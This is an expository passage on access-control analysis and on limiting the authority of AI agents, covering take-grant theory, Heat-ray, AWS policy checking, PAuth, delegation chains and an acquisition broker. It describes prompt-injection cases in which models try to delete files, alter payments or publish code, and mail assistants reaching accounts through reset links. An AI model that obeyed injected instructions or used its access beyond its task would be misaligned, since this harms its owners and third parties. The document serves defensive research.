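Rights can also pass in either direction along a take or grant arrow if the subjects at both ends cooperate. Suppose Bob can take rights from Alice, and Alice wants a right that only Bob has. Alice creates a new object and gives herself the take and grant rights over it. Bob takes the grant right from her and uses it to give his right to the object, and Alice then takes that right from the object.

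An island is a largest possible group of subjects connected by take or grant arrows in either direction. Each member can obtain any right that another member has. Rights can also pass between islands over a bridge, a path through passive objects with a suitable pattern of take and grant arrows.

Bishop illustrates these terms with a graph that has three islands. The first contains the subjects p and u, the second contains only w, and the third contains y and s′. One bridge connects u to w through an object, and another connects w to y. Subject s′ can take rights from an object s, which has the right to read q. By the model's main theorem, p can obtain the right to read q. First s′ takes the right from s and shares it with y. The right then passes to w, then to u, and then to p.

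By the theorem, a subject can obtain a right it doesn't already have exactly when such a chain exists. Something must hold the right, a subject must be able to take it from there (or hold it already), and islands and bridges must connect that subject to the one obtaining the right. Checking this takes one search of the starting graph, without trying out sequences of commands. The search takes time proportional to the graph's size, even though subjects can create any number of new objects. *A Practical Formal Model for Safety Analysis in Capability-Based Systems* (Spiessens and Van Roy, 2005) states that adding one subject for each original one is enough to account for everything creation can contribute.

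The answer assumes that everyone helps. In Bishop's example, p gets the right only if u, w, y and s′ all cooperate. A second, equally fast test checks whether a subject can steal a right, meaning obtain it without any original holder granting it.

Bishop also uses rules for the movement of information. If one subject can write to an object and another can read it, information can pass from the first to the second through the object, which he compares to a mailbox. The model keeps these flows separate from transfers of rights, so it would understate the reach of a mail assistant that finds a working password in an old message. It would show that the assistant had received information, but not that it could now get into the account the password opens. An analyst would have to add the arrow from the assistant to the account separately.

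### Bounds on authority

Take-grant analysis assumes that every active program will pass on all its access, an assumption Miller and Shapiro criticised. Calculating exactly how rights will spread would require predicting what every program will do, which isn't possible in general. Miller therefore calculates sets that are certain to include the exact answer.

Let EA be eventual authority, which covers everything a party will be able to bring about. Let TA be the bound calculated only from the arrangement of permissions, and BA the bound that also uses what the analyst knows about some programs' behaviour. Then:

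EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

Each set is contained in the next. If Bob's access to Carol isn't in BA, it can't be in EA, so the analyst knows Bob will never have it. If it is in BA, the analyst knows only that he might. TA is easier to calculate than BA but gives more false alarms. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later turned these informal ideas into definitions for a small programming language in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016).

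Spiessens and Van Roy developed a way to calculate BA. They found that take-grant couldn't properly describe Alice's go-between, which lets Bob use Carol until Alice switches it off, because the model allows only active and passive behaviour. The go-between has to be active to use Carol. But in the model, if Bob can give the go-between access to himself, it will hand Carol over to him, which the real program would never do.

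Their first improvement describes each program by three distinctions: whether it starts an exchange or responds to one, whether it gives or receives, and whether it exchanges access or data. Combining these gives eight properties that a program may or may not have, and so 2⁸, or 256, kinds of behaviour. This still wasn't enough for the go-between, so they added a property for programs that relay access without using it themselves.

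The analysis then correctly finds that Bob may get access to Dennis, whom Carol is willing to share, but can't get direct access to Carol. This result depends on three restrictions: the go-between only relays, Carol never gives out access to herself, and Alice doesn't introduce Bob to Carol. It doesn't require knowing anything about Bob or Dennis, because the model assumes the worst case for unknown programs by giving them all eight properties.

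Each property left out is a claim that a program will never do something, and the result is safe only if all these claims are true. Spiessens and Van Roy warn that such claims are easy to get wrong. For instance, a program that is supposed to reveal nothing may leak information through its error messages.

They also found a simpler way to model programs that create other programs. The analyst can give the creator access to itself and expand its behaviour to include everything the programs it creates might do, instead of adding every possible new program to the graph. The same method could represent an agent that starts sub-agents within one system, by treating the agent and its sub-agents as one program with broader behaviour.

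### When nobody can specify the behaviour

An analyst has little reason to rule out any behavior by a language model. Even Claude Opus 5's low attack success rate in the Gray Swan test doesn't show that it will never pass something on. A safe calculation has to treat the model as an unknown program that may do anything its tools and accounts allow.

The calculation can still produce a useful limit if ordinary software surrounds the model. Spiessens and Van Roy showed that several simple parts can form a larger program with restrictions that one part alone wouldn't have. For example, if the software around the offline mail assistant in *Agentic Email* works as intended, the assistant can only write proposed replies to a file, however badly the model behaves. The person who reviews the file can still pass something on, so the analysis has to include that person.

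Outside services raise the same difficulty. An analyst who knows nothing about a shop's reset page or support staff has to assume, to be safe, that access to the mailbox may open the shop account. If the analyst assumes this for every untested site, almost every account with that email address counts as possibly reachable. Miller points out that a bound this broad leads people to reject acceptable arrangements.

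Testing the sites gives a more useful estimate, but it is no longer certain to be safe. Wang and colleagues recorded what 50 sites did in late 2024, and any of those sites could have changed its rules since. An analyst who relies on those results should keep them separate from limits that software enforces.

### Heat-ray and attack graphs

Organisations have an advantage over individuals because they can collect records from many of their own computers. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) uses such records to study an attack it calls an identity snowball. When an employee logs in, the computer typically receives a ticket that lets it act on the employee's behalf. An intruder who controls the computer can use this ticket to take over any other machine the employee administers. There the intruder can collect the tickets of other people who have logged in, and repeat the process.

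Heat-ray builds a graph from records of who logged in to which machine, who belongs to which group, and which people and groups have administrator rights on which machines. Group membership and administrator rights change slowly, but the system has to observe logins over a short period, such as a week. In the paper's example, an intruder on Alice's desktop computer gains access to her account and, through it, her laptop. Her account also belongs to a project group that administers a test machine, so the intruder can take over that machine too.

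Heat-ray proposes a short list of changes, such as removing Alice from the project group. It finds them by looking for a small number of arrows whose removal would cut off large parts of the graph. An administrator accepts or rejects each proposal, and the system learns from these decisions which changes would interfere with people's work. This feedback matters because the easiest way to make a graph safe is to remove access that employees need.

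Many useful changes were simple, such as removing administrator rights that people had kept after changing jobs, or narrowing a large group's access to machines that only a few members used. Some scripts logged in to many machines with one powerful account, which exposed that account to an intruder on any of them. The researchers rewrote one script to avoid this with fewer than 20 lines of new code.

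Dunagan and colleagues tested Heat-ray on data from one organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. Before the proposed changes, an intruder on almost any machine could have taken over many others. The changes reduced by 96% the number of machines from which an attack could reach a large part of the organisation. The researchers estimate that an administrator would need only a few hours to find these changes. The reduction is so large that small errors in the graph probably don't affect the main conclusion. However, results from one organisation don't show how common the problem is. The researchers analysed no others in detail because the data would show an intruder how to break in.

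Heat-ray can underestimate an intruder's reach. It misses anyone who didn't log in during the observation period, and its graph has no arrows for software flaws or for passwords in files. It can also overestimate that reach, because it treats every arrow as a step that works, even though a firewall or a divided network might block some. Dunagan and colleagues thought it unsafe to rely on such obstacles.

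In 2009, one group of researchers knew of no snowball attack on the internal network of a large company. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* reports that attackers and administrators now both use attack graphs, and names BloodHound as a prominent tool for making them. BloodHound originally concentrated on Microsoft's systems for managing users and computers. Security Boulevard reported in July 2025 that a new feature, OpenGraph, could add data from other systems, including GitHub and Snowflake. This reduces one source of undercounting, since an attack path can cross between different companies' products. But someone still has to supply the data for each system, and an employee's private accounts would normally be missing.

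### Checking cloud access policies

Cloud companies can analyse permissions more exactly because their customers write access rules in a formal language. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, the tool Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses for this. Zelkova takes one or more access policies, which state who may do what to which resource and under what conditions, and translates them into logical formulas. It then passes the formulas to SMT solvers, programs that can prove or disprove statements about text, dates, internet addresses and similar data.

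A customer can ask, for example, whether a policy allows public access to a storage folder. Testing sample requests might miss the one combination of conditions that makes the folder public. All Things Distributed's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (2019) explains that Zelkova's conclusions cover all possible requests because it relies on mathematical proof. The underlying problem is PSPACE-complete, like the second case in the table above, but a problem that is very hard in the worst case can still be manageable for the policies people usually write.

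According to *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, IAM Access Analyzer, an AWS service for checking permissions, shows customers who has access so they can confirm whether they intended it, without first having to know what to ask. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes how the service produces its output, a short set of statements about who can reach a resource. Gacek (2020), in *Automated Analysis of AWS Access Control*, says that the service determines "all possible access paths allowed by a resource policy".

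The analysis covers only what the policy allows, so it can be correct and still understate authority. If the policy allows one program to read a database and that program publishes everything it reads, the policy still lists only that program. A thief with a copy of the program's key may also look like a permitted user. In the Vercel case, checking customers' database policies alone wouldn't have revealed that valid keys were stored where an intruder could read them.

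Policy checks can also produce false alarms, partly because terms such as "public" need a definition. AWS looks for the trusted parties that a policy names, such as particular accounts or networks, and treats access beyond a small set of them as public. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues explain in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (2024) that a policy limited to one company's network may look public if every internet address counts as a separate party. Zelkova therefore counts the addresses and compares the total with a threshold. Its proof is exact for a given threshold, but choosing that threshold requires a judgment about how much access is too much.

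### Effective permissions for AI agents

Much recent work on agent permissions aims to calculate what a task needs, and Zhou and Zhang's 2026 survey describes several tools for doing this. MiniScope selects permissions that cover an agent's proposed plan, and AC4A works out which permissions an application's operations require. SkillScope replays tasks to find actions that a package of instructions and code allows but the task doesn't need. These tools can make a grant smaller, but they don't calculate everything the remaining grant makes possible.

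Zhou and Zhang also give a condition for checking whether a system allows more than its user approved:

α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the approved policy and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects it permits. M(P) consists of the credentials and rules that implement the policy, and ℰ gives the effects they actually allow. The function α translates those effects into the policy's terms. The condition requires the policy to permit every effect that the system allows.

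In their example, a user lets an agent send one summary to one recipient. The system turns this permission into a general credential for sending mail. The condition fails even though the credential is valid, because the credential works equally well for other documents and recipients.

Software can check the condition automatically if both sides use a suitably simple formal language, the translation never omits a resource the agent might affect, and the agent has no unmonitored way to act. For this purpose, Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts, which would list what each tool may read, send and change. A contract that lists too much would block useful work, while one that omits an effect would let it through unnoticed. Someone would also have to update the contract whenever the tool changed. Zhou and Zhang present the idea as a research direction and report no test of it.

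*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) implements and tests a system for a narrower problem. An agent with permission to obtain something, such as a rented computer, may receive more authority than the request suggests. In one example, a task allows an agent to spend 20 imaginary dollars on an isolated computer that can only read data. The price, order and delivery are correct, but the computer arrives with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. In another example, an agent uses four aliases to enrol four free workers when the limit is one. A spending limit wouldn't catch this because the workers cost nothing.

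The system takes as input the provider's authenticated record of the new resource, the resources the agent already has and the limits on the task. It works out what the new resource can actually do and adds this to a graph of the agent's other resources. It then checks whether the combination stays within the limits, and the agent can't use the new resource until this check is complete. The graph is necessary because two rights that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, a policy might let an agent read sensitive data or publish to outsiders, but not both.

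Zhu and Wang avoid the undecidable general question by accepting only kinds of resource that someone has described to the system in advance. If some information is missing, the system must either reject the resource or assume it has the most authority it could have, so it tends to overestimate the authority of unfamiliar resources. It would underestimate authority if a provider's record left out a right, or if the agent obtained something by a route the system didn't monitor. The safety proofs assume that neither happens.

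In tests covering five classes of resource, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another test, the researchers connected it to Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe cases caused an unauthorised request to start a container. The researchers chose these cases in advance, so the perfect scores are good evidence that the software follows its rules but weak evidence of how often it would be right about the resources agents ordinarily use.

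Their audit of existing information sources is more discouraging for practical use. They divided material from five sources into 32 units, and no single unit contained everything the system needs to approve a resource. An assistant's access to a mailbox would be even harder to assess, because the mail provider has no record of which outside accounts someone could recover through that mailbox.

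## Limiting what an agent can reach

An owner who can't list every account that depends on a mailbox can still keep the agent away from messages that could be used to get into those accounts. Other controls apply later and limit what the agent's tokens allow, which calls it can make and what it can hand to other agents. Zhou and Zhang sort recent research on these controls into four groups: setting a policy, giving agents identities and delegated permissions, checking actions, and controlling where data goes. They warn that a restriction can be lost between these stages even when each stage works as designed.

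### A separate mailbox and identity

Suppose the agent has its own email address, and the owner forwards it the messages it should handle. No shop or payroll site has that address on file for the owner, so reset links keep going to a mailbox the agent can't open. Password resets then give the agent access only to accounts registered to its own address, most of which it opened itself.

This protection is easy to undo. A rule that forwards all mail also forwards reset messages, and listing the agent's address as a recovery address for an account gives the agent a way into that account. Forwarded messages can still contain passwords or hidden instructions, and the agent can still write to people who trust it. The agent is also less useful, because it can't search years of old mail or tidy the owner's inbox. The arrangement works better for an assistant that books meetings from messages copied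 to it than for one meant to keep an inbox empty. The argument for it is based on how password resets work, not on trials with agents.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, recommends a similar separation for logins, with a distinct identity for each agent. For example, an employee could share one folder with the agent's account instead of letting the agent use the employee's session. The agent then can't use the employee's single sign-on to reach other systems, though this doesn't help much if the employee shares everything with the agent's account.

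The review also recommends that the agent's record list its tools, because an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments without anyone changing its code. Adding a tool should therefore require a new approval. But the review warns that heavy registration rules lead people to run agents without telling anyone, which leaves the organisation with no record of those agents.

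### Withholding reset and login messages

If the agent has to work in the owner's mailbox, software can remove reset links and login codes before the agent sees them. A perfect filter would prevent the agent from using the mailbox to get into any account where an emailed link or code is enough for access.

A filter that hides password-reset messages from an agent has to hold the Gmail token itself and pass on only what the agent may read, because an agent with its own token could fetch the hidden messages directly. Telling the agent to ignore those messages doesn't limit its reach, because it can still fetch them.

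Without the labels that Li and colleagues proposed, the filter must recognise messages from thousands of sites. Its mistakes would probably cluster by site, since each site sends nearly the same message every time. If the filter misses one shop's reset message, the agent can still reach the account at that shop, however many other messages the filter catches. Li and colleagues tested labelled messages, so their trial does not show how many unlabelled ones a filter would miss.

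The filter leaves other routes open, including passwords in ordinary messages, sessions in the owner's browser and support staff who make exceptions by email. It also stops the agent from finishing a sign-up that needs an emailed code. An agent that never sees reset messages can't warn its owner about an unexpected one, although the filter could pass on the sender and time and withhold only the link.

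### Narrower and shorter-lived grants

A narrower grant can stop a service from carrying out a harmful action that an agent requests, though it doesn't make the agent less likely to follow a malicious instruction. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured these two events separately. In one example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a file, the assistant retrieves text containing an instruction to delete the file, and the model tries to do so. A service that accepts a broad token may delete the file, while one that requires a specific scope for deletion will reject the request if the token lacks it.

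Let q be the model's request, t the task, I the set of actions and resources that the task permits, and p the policy the service applies. Then:

C(q, t) = 1 if q is not in I, and 0 otherwise

H(q, p, t) = C(q, t) if the service carries out q under p, and 0 otherwise

C records that the model has left its task, and H records that harm followed. Changing the policy can change H but not C.

Hagverdiyev wrote 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, and ran each ten times on five small models. The test system recorded the model's request once and replayed it unchanged under a broad token and three narrower arrangements, restoring the starting conditions each time. Any difference came from the policy, not from the model making a different choice. When a narrower policy refused a request, the model got one more try.

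| Model | Requests outside the task | Carried out with a broad token | Carried out with a narrow token | Safe next step after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 | 0 | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 | 0 | 93% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 | 0 | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 | 0 | 54% |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 | 0 | 100% |

With the broad token, harm followed 8.9% to 37.8% of valid decisions, depending on the model. The three narrower arrangements prevented all of this harm without refusing any permitted request. One of them also tied the token to a key, and another used a separate program to check the policy, but neither addition improved the results because the narrow scope alone had already prevented all the harm.

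A working check should produce zero here, because Hagverdiyev supplied the exact list of permitted actions and resources for each task. The accounts and files were artificial. The models are also much easier to mislead than the leading ones of late 2026, but that doesn't affect whether a service refuses a request. Such a list is harder to write for a real mailbox, where Google's read-only scope covers every message, so an agent can read a reset link without exceeding that scope.

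It is also unclear how much less useful agents become with narrow access. A "safe next step" could mean doing nothing, so the last column doesn't show how often the models finished the job. In a small extension using AgentDojo, an existing set of simulated office and banking tasks, attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad access and none of 24 with narrow access. The agents completed the user's task in five of the broad-access runs and six of the narrow-access runs. Narrowing access did no visible harm to task completion, but this is weak evidence because the agents failed most of their tasks either way.

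Shorter lifetimes limit how long someone can use a stolen or forgotten token. *Authorization Architectures* recommends giving the agent a basic identity for starting up and issuing authority for each action only when needed. But a chain of password resets can take only minutes, as it did in Mat Honan's case, so even a one-hour token leaves plenty of time. Very short lifetimes can also lead to broader access, according to the review, because people who have to approve access repeatedly tend to choose a broad "remember my approval" option.

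### Authorising a task instead of a type of action

Even a narrow scope usually specifies a type of action but not its details. If a user asks an agent to pay Bob $100, a bank that uses OAuth can only ask whether the agent may make transfers. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that finer scopes can't solve this, because the right amount may not be known yet, as when it is a quarter of a credit card balance. According to *Authorization Architectures*, the cloud controls that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer for agents can restrict which tools an agent calls, but they can't connect a call to the task that justifies it.

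PAuth, a system by Sharma and colleagues, lets each service determine from the user's own words which calls it should receive. In their example, the user asks to pay a quarter of their Citi card balance from their Chase account if the balance is over $1,000.

1. The user signs the text of the task so that the agent can't alter it, and the text goes to both banks.
2. A language model at each bank translates the text into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts the part that concerns that bank, which the paper calls a slice. Chase's slice is a transfer to the Citi card of balance ÷ 4, on condition that balance > 1,000.
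3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an "envelope", which contains the value and a record of where it came from, and which Citi has signed.
4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000 and that 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300, and makes the payment.

If a prompt injection leads the agent to request $301 or name a different recipient, the request doesn't match the slice, so Chase asks the user about that specific payment. The agent can't invent a higher balance because it can't forge Citi's signature.

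The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks from banking, workplace chat, travel, office work and shopping. They also made 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a price limit, and PAuth stopped all of them. With the tasks' original wording, only 71 of the 100 went through without a question to the user. All 100 went through once the researchers had reworded the vague ones to spell out the details.

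"Stopped" means the service asked the user for permission. The tests had no users, so they don't show how many people would have refused the 634 calls. The accounts were mock data. On one of the two test platforms, though, separate servers exchanged signed envelopes over a network, as real services would. Two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found no errors. They acknowledge that the tasks were favourable, since most were clear and self-contained and all the necessary tools were available.

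PAuth would help a mail assistant most with a precise request, such as sending one named invoice to the accountant. If the owner says "answer whatever needs an answer", the mail service can't predict the recipients or the text, and would have to ask the owner about almost every reply. PAuth stops an agent from using a permission for another purpose, but only at services that adopt it. A shop that hasn't adopted it would still accept a reset code from anyone who has one.

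Every service involved has to see the text of the task, which reduces privacy. Each one also has to run a language model, which cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task on average in the tests. Sharma and colleagues suggest that less sensitive sites could leave the checking to a trusted go-between that holds the OAuth tokens. The protection would then depend on that go-between.

Other systems attach restrictions to the data instead of the task. CaMeL and Fides, two of those in Zhou and Zhang's survey, track these restrictions as an agent processes the data and can apply them before a tool sends it anywhere. This could stop an assistant from passing a login code to a stranger even if it has permission to read and send mail. But answering mail normally means sending some of what the agent has read, so someone has to decide which information it may send and to whom.

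### Delegation that can only shrink

When an agent passes work to another agent, the second shouldn't get more authority than the first. Macaroons, an older kind of token, offer one way to ensure this. The holder of a macaroon can add restrictions before passing it on, such as a time limit or a single recipient, but can't remove existing ones. *Authorization Architectures* points out that this works only if the service receiving the token can interpret the restrictions.

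Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, keep the limits in a central record and check it at every access. Under their rules, an agent may use a permission r on an object o only if the agent belongs to the set

S(o) ∩ D(r, o)

S(o) contains the agents with an active session in a scope that covers the object. A scope here is an area of work, such as a project or department, not an OAuth label. D(r, o) contains the agents connected by an unbroken chain of valid delegations to a person who has that permission. An agent has to be in both sets.

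In one example, Bob has permission to view a folder that belongs to the engineering department. He delegates to an agent for one hour, and the agent opens a session in the engineering scope, so it can view the folder too. The agent loses access when the delegation expires, or earlier if someone removes its session from the scope or Bob loses his own access to the folder.

Unlike in OAuth token exchange, removing the first delegation breaks the chain for every later agent, unless another valid chain connects that agent to someone with the permission.

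Ibrahim and Li prove that whenever their rules grant an agent access, there is a person with the permission, a valid chain from that person to the agent, and an active session in the right scope. The proof doesn't establish that each agent in the chain has less authority than the one before. In another of their examples, an agent that reads documents comes across an instruction to publish a company's code, but cannot carry it out because it was delegated only the permission to read. However, the core rules appear to use the same delegation links for viewing and editing, so limiting that agent to reading would require an additional condition. They leave each field to define what counts as a narrower scope.

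The evaluation measured speed and did not include attacks. Ibrahim and Li generated synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 recorded relationships. In the largest Drive-like case, their rules made the median check 30% slower and the average check 2.2 times as slow, but the median was still under seven milliseconds, so the delay is unlikely to bother anyone. The bigger problem is that every service has to consult the central record. An unrelated shop has no reason to do so, so someone who reset the shop password through the mailbox would not trigger a check.

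Narrowing each delegation also doesn't necessarily limit the total. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorises the purchase of one item. The agent passes the job to two others, each allowed to buy one, and they buy two in total without either exceeding its limit. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record where one of them reserves the purchase before making it. Checking for an existing reservation and making a new one have to happen in a single step. The record must also cover retries, because an agent that gets no reply may order again after the first order has gone through.

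### When a permitted request returns new authority

All these limits apply to authority that somebody has already granted. Zhu and Wang designed their system for authority that an agent gains through the reply to a permitted request, which might provide a key or a rented computer with its own access.

Cloud companies already deal with one form of this problem. Amazon Web Services requires one permission to start a virtual server and another to attach a particular role to it, a role being a set of access rights that programs on the server can use. If it didn't require the second, anyone allowed to start a server could attach a powerful role and act through the server. Google Cloud likewise requires permission to act as a service account, an identity for programs, before someone can attach that account to a resource. Each company's rule covers only its own systems. Zhu and Wang want a rule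 that also covers free accounts, keys from other companies and newly created agents.

Their system puts a program called a broker between the agent and its providers. An acquisition goes through six stages:

1. **Propose:** the agent requests something, and the broker checks that the request fits the task.
2. **Reserve:** the broker sets aside any money or quota it will need.
3. **Dispatch:** the broker records the request and sends it to the provider.
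4. **Quarantine:** the broker stores whatever comes back where the agent can't use it.
5. **Resolve:** the broker works out what the resource can do from the provider's authenticated records, not from the description in the order. If a detail is missing, it assumes the worst case or refuses.
6. **Activate:** the broker checks the resource together with everything the agent already has. If the combination is acceptable, the agent receives a reference that works only through the broker, and never the credential itself.

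Every later use needs a new single-use permit, and the broker repeats its checks at the moment of use to catch changes since activation, such as a new policy. A refund restores the budget, but the key that came with the purchase may still work, so the broker keeps counting the key until there is proof that nobody can use it.

The argument for quarantine is that two orders can have identical prices, approvals and receipts and still produce resources with different access, so a check of the order alone can't always distinguish a safe result from an unsafe one. Zhu and Wang illustrated this with six simplified checks, including one that used only the amount and one that used only the OAuth scope. All six accepted all 60 test cases, 40 of which were unsafe. Zhu and Wang had designed the cases to pass those checks, so the result shows that such checks can fail but not how often this happens in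 real payment or login systems.

The full system classified all 60 cases correctly. The 40 unsafe cases covered eight kinds of problem in each of five classes of resource: paid services, usage quotas, computers, credentials and new agents. The system stopped 25 of them at activation, five at delivery and ten at the moment of use. A separately written checker reached the same decision in every case and detected all 89 records that the researchers had deliberately altered.

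The tests used inert credentials and no real accounts, and the containers in the Docker test ran locally without network access. The researchers also made 54 tool calls using parts of two real coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, but they fixed the calls in advance instead of having a language model choose them. The tests therefore don't show whether an agent doing ordinary work could get what it needs through the broker.

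Zhu and Wang's audit of published material suggests that it would often struggle. They looked for 39 details in each of 32 units of material, and 1,230 of the 1,248 were missing. This is partly because most of the material came from specifications for payments, agent communication and tool calls, which have other purposes. A provider's own records would fill some of the gaps, but someone would have to build and maintain a way of interpreting them for each provider.

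The safety proofs rest on eleven assumptions. The first and most demanding is that every acquisition, every returned resource and every protected use passes through the broker. Zhu and Wang therefore exclude general command-line tools and direct network access from their coding-agent tests, though these provide much of a coding agent's usefulness. The proofs also assume that the provider's records are authentic, that the broker recognises when two names refer to the same account, and that it can find out what happened to a request that timed out.

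A mail assistant can easily break the same assumption. If a service sends a new key or login link to a mailbox that the agent reads directly, the agent has it before the broker can quarantine it. The broker would also have to handle incoming mail, much like the filter for reset messages.

### Confirmation by the owner

Asking owners to confirm an action can stop it after every earlier measure has failed. But confirmation doesn't stop anything they approve, and it takes their attention. Of the 100 tasks in the PAuth tests, 44 needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five. Sharma and colleagues argue that people can't realistically verify such a stream of technical details and therefore turn on automatic approval.

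*Authorization Architectures* recommends asking the owner to confirm only consequential actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, and relying on narrow tokens and logging for low-risk reading. A confirmation request should show exactly what the agent will do, what data it involves and which sources influenced it, rather than just asking "Allow this action?" The owner should be able to approve the action once, narrow it, edit it or refuse it.

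Ranking actions by risk works badly for password resets, because opening an email looks like low-risk reading even when the message contains a link that gives access to a bank account. The password is changed on another company's site, and that company doesn't know an agent is involved. A mail assistant with a browser would need to get the user's approval before following a reset link or submitting a new password. The browser software would have to enforce this, because a misled model might not ask.

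Zhou and Zhang suggest asking the owner fewer questions by separating choices within an approved task from changes to the task. If the owner has approved sending a report to the contact at a partner company, the agent can use a trusted directory to find that the contact is Alice. If a document then contains an instruction to copy in Bob, the agent needs a new approval, because the owner never agreed to that. They also describe SUDP, a system that ties each approval to a standard description of one operation. A separate program holds the credentials and carries out only the matching operation, so an agent can't get approval for one operation and perform another.

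### Revocation

Revocation stops an agent from using its access again, provided that the services check for it. *Authorization Architectures* recommends revoking access when a task ends, when someone changes the agent's model or removes a tool, and when there are signs of a leak or an injection. It also distinguishes suspending an agent from retiring it, and revoking access from deleting the agent's record, which investigators may need later. Revoking too readily interrupts legitimate work, and an agent that stops halfway through a job may leave the owner to work out which parts it finished.

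Revoking an agent's access prevents less the further an action has gone. Withdrawing access to a mailbox blocks future reading, but Zhou and Zhang note that it doesn't control information the agent has already stored, and nobody can recall what a recipient has already received. If the agent used a reset link for another account before the owner acted, the owner has to recover that account separately and end the agent's sessions there, since few consumer services are likely to end them automatically.

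The outcome of an action is sometimes unknown. If an agent orders something and the connection fails, revoking the agent's access prevents another attempt but doesn't cancel the order or show whether it went through. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request and treating the item as possibly bought until the shop confirms what happened.

Shared agents complicate revocation further. VERA, another system in the survey, lets an agent keep its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation remains. This prevents one person from cutting off an agent that a colleague still needs, but someone who withdraws their approval can't assume the agent has lost access.
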